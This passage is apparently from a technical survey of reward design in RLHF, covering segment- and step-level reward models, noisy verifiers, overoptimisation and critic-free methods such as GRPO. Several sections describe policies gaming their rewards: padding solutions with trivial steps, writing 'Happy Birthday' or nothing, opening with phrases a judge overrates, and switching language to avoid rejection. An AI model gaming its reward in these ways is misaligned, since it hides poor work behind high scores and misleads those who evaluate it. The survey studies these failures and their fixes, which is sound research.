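A single score for a whole response doesn't show which part is at fault, but a token is often too small to judge. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples such as "cod" and "redd", tokens whose contribution depends on the letters that follow. Most reward models process text from left to right, so they have to score such a fragment without the rest of the word.

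Yin and colleagues chose segments, which are usually longer than a token and shorter than a sentence. They started a new segment wherever the supervised model's next-token prediction was uncertain, with an entropy above a cutoff of 1.75. After "the Eiffel", for example, "Tower" is almost certain, so it belongs to the same segment. Cutoffs between 1.75 and 2.25 gave segments averaging 10 to 22 tokens and worked better than 1.5, which gave shorter segments.

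The reward model learns from ordinary comparisons of whole responses. It scores each of a response's $N$ segments, and the average stands for the response:

$$e_\phi(x, y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_\phi(s_i, a_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is a segment and $s_i$ is the text before it. The usual Bradley–Terry loss compares the average scores of the two responses. Nobody labels the segments, so the model has to learn from many comparisons which ones matter.

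PPO needs rewards on a steady scale, but typical segment scores change over a response. The researchers therefore used a regression on $\log p$ to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the scores at each relative position $p$, where $p = 1$ is the end of the response. They subtracted the mean from each segment's score, divided by the standard deviation, and split the result evenly among the segment's tokens.

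They compared four units using the same preference data and a 3.8-billion-parameter model, Phi-3-mini:

| Unit | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 18.89 | 25.1 | 7.33 |
| Whole response | 27.05 | 31.3 | 7.46 |
| Sentence | 25.56 | 32.8 | 7.51 |
| Segment | 31.05 | 34.0 | 7.65 |
| Token | 27.82 | 27.2 | 7.58 |

Segment rewards came first on all three tests, and again with two other starting models. The order of the other rewards was less consistent. On Arena-Hard, token rewards did worse than a whole-response reward with this model, but clearly better with the other two.

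The segment method also depends heavily on its normalisation. Its AlpacaEval score fell to 19.64% without normalisation and to 17.34% with one fixed mean and standard deviation for all segments. Both are far below the 27.05% for an ordinary whole-response reward, so scoring smaller units is not enough to improve PPO without the right scaling. Splitting each segment's reward evenly across its tokens has a less consistent effect. Leaving the reward at the last token instead lowered the AlpacaEval score to 25.98% but raised the Arena-Hard score to 39.1%, with longer answers.

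### Sentence and token reward models

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, defined a sentence's reward as the change it causes in a running score. If every sentence had the same weight, these changes would add up to the final score minus the prompt's score, and the model would be an ordinary reward model. They therefore had the model learn a weight $w_i$ for each sentence $c_i$:

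$$r(x, y) = \sum_i w_i \big[r_\phi(x, c_1, \dots, c_i) - r_\phi(x, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1})\big]$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the model is again trained on comparisons of whole responses. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses, it was right 80.7% of the time. A whole-response model scored 78.0% and a token-level model 76.4%.

The gain for the policy is harder to judge. Qiu and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE++, which uses PPO's clipped objective without a critic. When another language model judged the responses, the sentence-level policy beat the whole-response policy in 58.5% of comparisons, but in only 51.4% after an adjustment for length. The sentence-level policy beat the token-level policy in 53.4% of comparisons before the adjustment and 62.8% after it.

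Both studies also tested whether an ordinary reward model can score the pieces without further training. Yin and colleagues' policy scored 14.39% on AlpacaEval 2 with such rewards, lower than before PPO. In Qiu and colleagues' test, a policy trained on scores from a model trained to judge sentences beat one trained on changes in an ordinary model's score 76.5% of the time, or 59.5% after adjusting for length. RED, however, used the same kind of score changes and improved on PPO.

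With the trained models, later text can still change an earlier piece's reward, which is the same source of bias as in ABC. Qiu and colleagues' weights depend on the finished response, and Yin and colleagues' normalisation depends on its final number of segments.

Token-level labels can work when individual words are easy to judge. In *Token-level Proximal Policy Optimization for Query Generation*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to suggest web searches based on a user's history. Llama 3 70B labelled each word 2 if it was relevant and 1 if it was not, and each token was given its word's label. The reward model learned from these labels and from an overall score for each response.

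Since even an irrelevant word has a positive label, longer responses would collect more reward. The researchers multiplied the reward at position $l$ by

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\alpha(l - l_0) - 6}}$$

where $l_0$ is a suggested length. With $\alpha = 1$, the factor is close to 1 up to that length and falls to one half six tokens later. On a public dataset, relevance rose from 47.65 with ordinary PPO to 50.00. The model that supplied the labels also judged the results, so this may partly measure how well the policy learned that model's tastes. Search queries are also lists of keywords, and few other kinds of text can be judged word by word.

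In one example from Yin and colleagues, an answer about earthquakes repeated the same sentence several times. Their segment-level model gave the repeats consistently low rewards, but a token-level model gave high rewards to some of the repeated words.

### Where step labels come from

In step-by-step reasoning, the step is a natural unit to score. A process reward model (PRM) gives each step a score, often the probability that it is correct. Training labels for PRMs come from three main sources.

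**People.** PRM800K, the best-known human-labelled dataset, has 800,000 step labels for only 12,000 problems, or about 67 labels per problem.

Labelling each step by repeated completions gives a Monte Carlo estimate of its value, which requires an answer key and a lot of computation. The label measures how often the model reaches the right answer from that step, not whether the step is correct, so a false step gets a good label if the model usually corrects the mistake later.

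**Other models.** In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. The vote matched their own labels on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. At 89% agreement, a 20-step solution would have about two wrong labels.

Training on the votes, which required no answer key, produced a slightly better PRM than training on labels from a checker that was given the correct answer. The two PRMs scored 67.5 and 66.4 respectively on ProcessBench, which tests how well a model finds the first mistake in a solution. According to Rahman and colleagues, giving the checker the answer made it accept too many flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and reject too many sound steps in solutions that ended incorrectly.

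### How policies exploit step scores

Even with accurate labels, a trainer has to decide how to combine the steps' scores. If each step of a five-step solution scores 0.8, the total is 4.0. Repeating two steps raises the total to 5.6 without improving the answer. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reported this kind of repetition in training. Its Delta method instead rewards the differences between neighbouring steps' scores. Most of the scores then cancel in the sum, so extra steps no longer raise the total without limit.

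Some PRMs create the opposite incentive. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the logarithm of a step's probability of being correct as a possible reward. This logarithm is negative unless the step is certain to be correct, so every uncertain step lowers the total reward. A step with a 90% chance of being correct lowers it by 0.105, and ten such steps lower it by 1.05. A policy can therefore increase its total reward by writing fewer steps.

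Rahman and colleagues found that dividing by the number of steps does not stop a policy from gaining reward by adding steps. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with GRPO and several reward formulas. One formula gave 60% of the weight to the PRM's assessment of the whole solution and 40% to the share of steps marked correct. If three of four steps are correct, the second part contributes 0.30 to the reward. Adding 16 trivial correct steps raises that to 0.38. The policy learned to add such steps, and in one example its solution to the same problem grew from 19 steps to 39 as training continued.

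Another formula divided each step's reward by the total number of steps, and the policy learned to put its whole solution into a single step. Without rules about the format, the policy learned to add a different problem that it had already solved. The reward model gave full marks for that one, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. Requiring exactly one answer with no text after it prevented this.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum with the minimum, on the grounds that one wrong step can ruin a solution. If $w$ is the step with the lowest score, the reward credited to step $t$ of $n$ is

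$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

For a four-step solution whose third step is wrong, the two rules give:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| Credit, sum | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Credit, minimum | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

With the sum, even the wrong step gets a small positive credit before any baseline is subtracted, and the opening step gets the most. In Cheng and colleagues' runs, opening steps that planned the solution scored well, while steps that carried out the plan risked mistakes. The policy learned to plan without solving anything. Training collapsed by its 25th step, and by the 80th the average score on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training.

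With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and reached the same accuracy as training on final answers in about 30% as many steps. But in every run that used only PRM scores, the policy eventually exploited them in another way. In the most detailed example, this happened at step 270, when the policy began to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Such a response contains no wrong step, and a PRM that processes text from left to right cannot detect that no solution will follow.

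### Adding final answers to step scores

Cheng and colleagues prevented this by adding a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems. With a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, the results were:

| Reward | Average on five benchmarks (%) | Average without AMC 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 48.3 | 45.3 |
| Minimum of step scores only | 49.3 | 45.4 |
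| Minimum of step scores, plus some final answers | 53.3 | 46.0 |

The second column, calculated from the published scores, shows that nearly all of the mixture's advantage came from one benchmark. The researchers report the best checkpoint from each run, so their results don't show the later collapse of the run that used only step scores. The mixture also had the highest average with two other models, by 2 to 3 points. Its clearer benefits are faster learning and, when some final answers are included, stability.

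Training can still fail with the mixture. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The answer checker accepted them, the PRM did not penalise the repetition, and training collapsed in five gradient steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that every model tested exploited a PRM trained on step labels, even when the reward also included final answers. A PRM trained without such labels held up better, though one model learned to stop after a single correct step.

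Other recent fixes limit when the step scores count:

- *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives any solution with the right final answer the full reward of 1, whatever its steps scored. It deducts 0.3 from wrong solutions that go round in circles.
- *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), which trains models that act over several turns, recommends making credit for steps depend on final success. It also found that token-level rewards worked less well than step-level ones, possibly because they were noisier.
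- *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) uses the step scores to guide early training, then reduces their weight to zero between updates 20 and 30, so that later updates depend only on the outcome. With a fixed weight, its video-editing agents kept gathering evidence but often stopped before producing a result.

The last of these fixes prevented most of the exploitation, but the final score was only 0.568, compared with 0.559 for training on outcomes alone. Rahman and colleagues got a larger gain by using step judgements to filter the updates. If the PRM rates the whole solution favourably, only its correct steps receive positive credit, and if not, only its wrong steps receive negative credit. This raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 41.1% to 44.0%. Without a penalty on the number of steps, however, the policy learned to add so many that the PRM missed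 most of the mistakes.

In their main result, the PRM writes out a check of every step, but the policy receives only the final verdict rather than a separate reward for each step. A policy trained this way scored 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained with a reward based on the true answers. Checking each step can therefore improve a reward even when the policy gets a single score at the end.

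### What finer judgements cost

Finer labels don't have to take more time. In Wu and colleagues' study, annotators took about six minutes per question to mark the errors in one response, the same as to compare four responses in pairs, and both tasks cost $1.65. Writing a full answer took about 15 minutes. The finer labels were also less noisy, because "does this sentence contain a false claim?" is a more concrete question than "which response is better?" Their completeness model predicted the right order for 70.9% of pairs, compared with 57.2% for the ordinary preference model, which was not much better than guessing.

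This is the closest there is to a comparison at equal labelling cost, and it favours finer labels. But it covers only one task and a small model, and the gain in overall quality was uncertain. Yin and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues also kept the labels equal by training all their reward models on the same whole-response comparisons. Their results show that using a smaller unit can extract more from existing data, but not whether finer labels are worth paying for. No published study of process reward models seems to have spent the same budget on step labels and on whole-response labels and then trained a policy on each.

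Finer rewards also take work to design, because someone has to define the errors, choose a unit for each and set the weights, all of which can change with the task. The policy can also raise each added score without improving its answer. Wu and colleagues needed a relevance model to restrain the factuality reward, and nearly every step-based reward described here needed a length limit, a repetition penalty or a check on the final answer.

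## When the reward is wrong, noisy or nearly constant

Working out which tokens led to a score helps only if the score reflects how good the response is. Random errors in the reward weaken the training signal, so learning takes longer. Systematic errors favour some kinds of bad response, and the policy learns to produce them. A reward that hardly differs between responses gives PPO almost nothing to learn from, even if it ranks them all correctly.

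### How much labellers disagree

Much of the error in a reward model comes from the people who supply the comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues report that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and that a separate group who did not produce any of it agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. They also tested how well reward models predict the preferences of new people by splitting their labellers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The models predicted the held-out group's preferences with 69.6 ± 0.9% accuracy, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4% for the labellers they had been trained on.

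Disagreement between labellers limits how accurate any reward model can be, but the agreement rate alone doesn't determine that limit. If some pairs are toss-ups and the rest are obvious, an agreement rate of 72.6% means that a perfect model would match a labeller only about 73% of the time. If every pair is equally hard, each labeller disagrees with the majority view about 16% of the time, and a perfect model would reach 84%. An accuracy of 69.6% could therefore be close to the limit or well below it.

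A trained reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so PPO can't average out the model's errors by sampling that response again, even if those errors came from random labelling mistakes. Errors that vary randomly each time a response is scored are a milder problem.

### What random errors cost

The cost is easiest to calculate for a verifiable reward of 1 or 0. Suppose the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a correct one with probability $\rho^-$. If $r$ is the correct reward and $\tilde r$ the one the checker gives, then

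$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = \rho^+ + J\,r, \qquad J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) use $J$ to compare checkers. If the checker flips each verdict with probability $p$, then $J = 1 - 2p$. At $p = 0.2$, correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong answers 0.2, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.6.

PPO's critic can learn the constant part, $\rho^+$, which leaves advantages that average 0.6 times the size they would have with accurate rewards. Rescaling the advantages restores their average size but enlarges the noise by the same factor. If the policy is right half the time, the noisy rewards vary as much as accurate ones would, so PPO needs about 2.8 times as many responses ($1/0.6^2$) to estimate the gradient equally well.

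*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses GRPO as a competition between correct and incorrect ways of reasoning. When $J$ is positive, the correct ones eventually come to dominate, and noise mainly changes how long this takes. When $J$ is zero, neither has an advantage, and when it is negative, the incorrect ones come to dominate.

PPO can tolerate a lot of this noise. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, which leaves $J$ at only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were reversed. With half the questions reversed, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4, so the formula doesn't predict every failure.

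With a KL penalty, random reward errors can permanently lower accuracy as well as slow learning. If the penalty has strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Random errors reduce the multiplier for a correct answer, relative to a wrong one, from $e^{1/\beta}$ to $e^{J/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model is right 20% of the time and $\beta = 0.25$. The best policy is then right 93% of the time with accurate rewards, but only 73% of the time when $J = 0.6$. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.15 would close this gap, but training for longer would not.

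If the error rates are known, the trainer can correct the reward instead. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections. The backward correction undoes the formula above by subtracting $\rho^+$ from the reward and dividing by $J$. This restores the average signal but magnifies the noise, fivefold when $J = 0.2$. The forward correction needs only the rate of wrongly rejected answers and was more stable under heavy noise. Gupta and Joshi report that the corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points of accuracy with real checkers. Both corrections assume one error rate for all correct answers and another for all wrong ones.

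### Random rewards that seemed to work

A coin toss contains no information about whether an answer is correct, so training on coin tosses should teach a model nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found otherwise when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. Its accuracy on MATH-500 started at 49.4% and rose with every reward they tried:

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
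|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

The effect depended heavily on the model and the test. OLMo2-7B improved significantly only with rewards for correct answers. On AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended, rewards based on anything other than correct answers changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

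With a random reward, the advantage is unrelated to the response, so the updates that raise and lower each token's probability cancel on average. Any consistent improvement must come from another part of training. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which restricts rare tokens more than likely ones and so can favour behaviour the model already tends to produce.

One such habit is writing Python code while reasoning, without running it. Qwen's accuracy was 60.9% on answers with code and 28.0% on answers without it, and random rewards raised the share with code from 65% to over 90%. That change explains only part of the gain. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, an increase to 90% would have added about 8 points, and using code in every answer would have added about 11.5, leaving 10 points or more unexplained.

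Memorisation is a possible explanation for gains from incorrect rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen also scored much lower with its official chat template than without it, so much of the apparent gain may be recovery from the template's effect. On a new benchmark that the models could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

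Other researchers doubt that these explanations are enough. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, and notes that the evidence of contamination covers test sets such as MATH-500. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the maths questions with random tokens. The effects of training differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a maths problem. This suggests that random updates can strengthen useful behaviour that the prompt already brings out.

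These results weaken the case that PPO tolerates noise. Lv and colleagues' successful run also used a Qwen model and MATH-500, and its starting score of 4.82% is far below the 41.6% that Shao and colleagues measured for the same model. Much of the improvement probably came from presenting answers correctly, which may not require accurate rewards. The problem is widespread, since 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model.

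### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

Suppose a checker's only mistake is to accept every answer that begins with a certain phrase. If 1% of wrong answers begin that way, $J$ is 0.99 and the checker looks almost perfect. But a policy that is right half the time earns 0.5 on average, while any answer that begins with the phrase earns 1. Using the phrase has an advantage of 0.5, so PPO makes it more common, and the checker's error rate rises during training.

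Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues used arithmetic tasks to test triggers that can make a checker accept wrong answers. When the checker accepted any answer containing "python", the share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time, because the trigger offered too little extra reward. How fast a policy learns an exploit depends on how much extra reward the exploit brings and how often the policy already produces it by chance.

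The same thing happens with errors that nobody planted. One language-model judge tended to approve answers that opened with stock phrases, and 94% of the trained policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty responses. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The checkers' values of $J$ are 0.90 and 0.50, but the more important difference may be that a policy can learn what makes the language-model checker accept a wrong answer.

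Systematic errors do less harm when the policy can't trigger them. Zhu and colleagues replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them, but training did not collapse. Wrongly rejecting answers can also change behaviour. When a checker rejected answers in English, a policy learned to answer in Chinese.

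### The rise and fall of true quality

A reward model trained on human comparisons can have many such weaknesses, and nobody knows in advance where they are. Overoptimisation occurs when training keeps raising the reward model's score after the responses have stopped improving. Measuring it directly would require new human judgements throughout training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model and treated its score as true quality.

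The gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then used PPO, without a KL penalty, to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy on each proxy's scores. The proxy score rose throughout training, but the gold score rose and then fell.

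The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the two, the gain in gold score was approximately

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the runs. The $a$ term represents the early gain, and $b$ controls how quickly the proxy stops being a good guide. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The whole gain is gone at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The formula does not hold very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.

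Larger proxy reward models allowed more training before the peak. In the PPO runs, $a$ was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, while $b$ fell steadily as the proxies grew. Under the formula, raising $a/b$ from 3 to 4 with $a$ fixed multiplies the KL divergence at the peak by 7.4 and doubles the peak gain.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's preferences little better than chance. Four times as much new data gave a clear improvement, but repeating the same data four times made no difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but it did not overoptimise sooner, as its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

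Independent errors in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the gold score and an error, which are independent and normally distributed. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then favours both high gold scores and positive errors. If the errors have a quarter of the variance of the gold scores, each extra point of proxy score adds 0.8 points of gold score on average, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but doesn't fall.

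Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to prefer length, even when extra length no longer helps. The experiment leaves out the errors of real labellers, who can prefer a response that only appears to be good. The gold and proxy models also share an architecture and may make the same errors, which would make the proxies look safer than they are.

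### Later work on the curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit. When quality was measured by GPT-4's preferences, the formula had half the error of a quadratic fit. Correcting the training objective for response length changed the results but did not prevent overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

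Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they proved that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, moving further from the reference model can't help, because the comparisons contain no more information about which responses are best.

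Extra data therefore has sharply diminishing returns. If $p$ is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 37%. The researchers tested this range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gain closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, though $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The pattern held, with a slightly looser fit, when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels.

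The rule suggests letting the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but it doesn't give PPO users a precise stopping point. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL divergence to reach the same gold score than choosing the best of several responses.

### Pattern collapse and PPO-max

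Real training has no gold score to show when quality peaks. Zheng and colleagues saw the reward rise while people and GPT-4 found the responses no better. They call this failure "pattern collapse", in which the policy settles on a few kinds of response that the reward model overrates. Responses became longer, perplexity fell because the policy assigned higher probability to its tokens, and the KL divergence from the supervised model rose. The reward distribution also developed a long tail of unusually high scores.

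Their reward model had faults a policy could exploit. Among the test pairs where it disagreed most with people, the Chinese version gave higher scores to longer responses with invented facts. The English version gave low scores to responses that admitted to lacking information and high scores to confident, misleading ones.

The researchers compared many settings for keeping PPO stable:

| Setting | Effect on collapse |
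|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by their running spread | None; training followed the same course as without it |
| Normalising rewards and clipping them to ±0.3 | Postponed it; the warning signs kept rising |
| Tight clipping of advantages | Similar to clipping rewards |
| Changing PPO's clipping range | Little effect |
| Bonus for higher entropy | Lasting stability, but a 10% change in one threshold made training fail |
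| KL penalty of 0.05 at each token | Lasting stability |

The recommended recipe, PPO-max, combines normalised and clipped rewards with the KL penalty. It also trains the critic before the policy, limits the size of gradients, clips the critic's loss, keeps only a small store of past responses and mixes in pretraining data. Training remained stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts designed to test harmlessness, people preferred PPO-max's responses in 62% of comparisons and the supervised model's in 5%. For helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%.

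These experiments are better evidence of which settings kept training steady than of which gave the best responses. Zheng and colleagues ran most of the comparisons with a 7-billion-parameter model on a subset of their Chinese data, and stopped many runs before the results peaked. Human raters judged the final recipe, not each setting on its own.

### When the scores barely differ

Zheng and colleagues noticed another problem with judging reward models by accuracy. Their reward model was about as accurate after 200 training steps as after a full pass through the data, yet PPO worked poorly with the early version. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, which Zheng and colleagues did not test.

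Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose one reward model gives three responses 1.0, 0.5 and 0, and another gives them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Both rank the responses perfectly, but after subtracting the average, the first gives weights of ±0.5 and the second only ±0.01. Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big]$$

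The reward variance for a prompt is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses that the policy writes to it. A reward model can separate good responses from bad ones in general and still produce a low variance if it gives similar scores to the responses this policy tends to write.

They proved that the time needed to raise the true reward by a set amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls to a thousandth, this lower bound rises tenfold. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response, they also proved that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model only has to give a clearly higher score to one good response that the policy sometimes produces.

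To test this, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with RLOO, a critic-free method. A strong reward model provided the true reward. They also made a flattened copy of it, which kept every ranking but moved the scores closer together. All the rewards were on the same overall scale:

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
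| Learned from the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0 |
| Learned half from the policy's responses, half from other models' | 0.555 | 64.0 |
| Learned from other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100 |
| True reward, flattened | 0.111 | 100 |

The flattened reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. Across the reward models, improvement after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation is partly due to including the flattened model, and only a handful of models were compared.

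Accuracy became more important as training continued. With the learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match. A good reward model needs both accuracy and variance, and a benchmark that tests only accuracy on other models' responses can miss both.

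Multiplying all the scores by ten would speed up training if the scores and gradients were exact, but it also magnifies the reward model's mistakes and the critic's errors, so it only partly solves the problem. The theory assumes exact gradients, whereas in practice they are estimated from a limited number of sampled responses, and noise can easily obscure small differences in score. The extreme case, in which every response to a prompt earns the same score, matters most for methods without a critic.

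### What the KL penalty can fix

A KL penalty can stop a policy before it reaches outputs where the reward model is unreliable, but it does not make the reward model more reliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, their measure of quality, so its effect was like stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. The result is compatible with the lasting stability in Zheng and colleagues' runs, because a penalty that stops the policy from moving further also keeps it from collapsing.

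Some exploits also incur only a small KL penalty. Suppose the reference model would open with a certain phrase once in 1,000 responses. A policy that always opens with it adds $\log 1000$, or about 6.9, to the log-ratio of each response. At InstructGPT's KL coefficient of 0.02, this deducts only 0.14 from the reward. If the reward model overrates the phrase by more than that, using it increases the total reward after the penalty.

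The KL penalty makes a nearly constant reward harder to learn from. If two responses differ by 0.01 in score, a penalty of strength 0.02 outweighs that difference whenever the higher-scoring response has a log-ratio more than 0.5 above the other's. The policy then learns mainly to stay close to the reference model.

### What clipping and ensembles can fix

Reward clipping keeps a few extreme scores from dominating an update. It doesn't correct errors within the limits, and it gives all responses beyond a limit the same reward. At ±0.3 standard deviations, about three-quarters of normally distributed scores lie outside the limits, so most responses receive one of two values. This removes the incentive for very high scores but also discards real differences in quality. Zheng and colleagues also updated the mean and spread during training, so the upper limit could rise along with the policy's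 scores, which may be why clipping only postponed the collapse.

Ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, work to the extent that the models make different mistakes, because averaging reduces independent errors but not shared ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language-model judges carry about as much information as two independent ones. If all pairs of judges are equally correlated, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, and even a hundred such judges would carry less information than 2.5 independent ones. Aouad and colleagues list several studies in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation, including one by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title includes the phrase "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Razin and colleagues suggest that ensembles also help because several models are less likely than one to give all of a policy's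 responses nearly the same score.

Correcting the reward deals with the cause. Gao and colleagues estimated the effect of collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model during a run. If the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, their formula predicts an extra gain of $b\,d \log k$. They assumed, without testing it, that $a$ and $b$ stay the same and that the distances add up.

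Retraining on known exploits can also work, though the benefit may not last. In one set of experiments in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers retrained a judge on the meaningless responses it had wrongly approved. The average number of wrong approvals during training fell from 655 to 42, and the eight runs that had collapsed because of them no longer did. A new search then found other responses that the retrained judges wrongly approved 9% to 31% of the time.

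## Training without a critic, and the case for keeping one

PPO's critic takes a lot of compute to train, and its predictions often miss the points where a response became more or less likely to succeed. Critic-free methods instead compare several responses to the same prompt. This takes less compute, but it gives every token in a response the same credit. How much information is lost depends on what a trained critic's predictions capture beyond the difficulty of the prompt.

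### Comparing responses to one prompt

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Kool, van Hoof and Welling proposed in 2019, samples $k$ responses to a prompt. It compares each response's reward with the average of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of the whole response $i$, including any KL penalty. The baseline is computed only from the other responses, so it does not depend on response $i$, and the gradient estimate stays correct on average.

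Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compares each reward with the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

GRPO then applies PPO's clipped objective, but it moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the penalty in PPO's reward adds up over the tokens, which may discourage long responses.

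Suppose four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 0:

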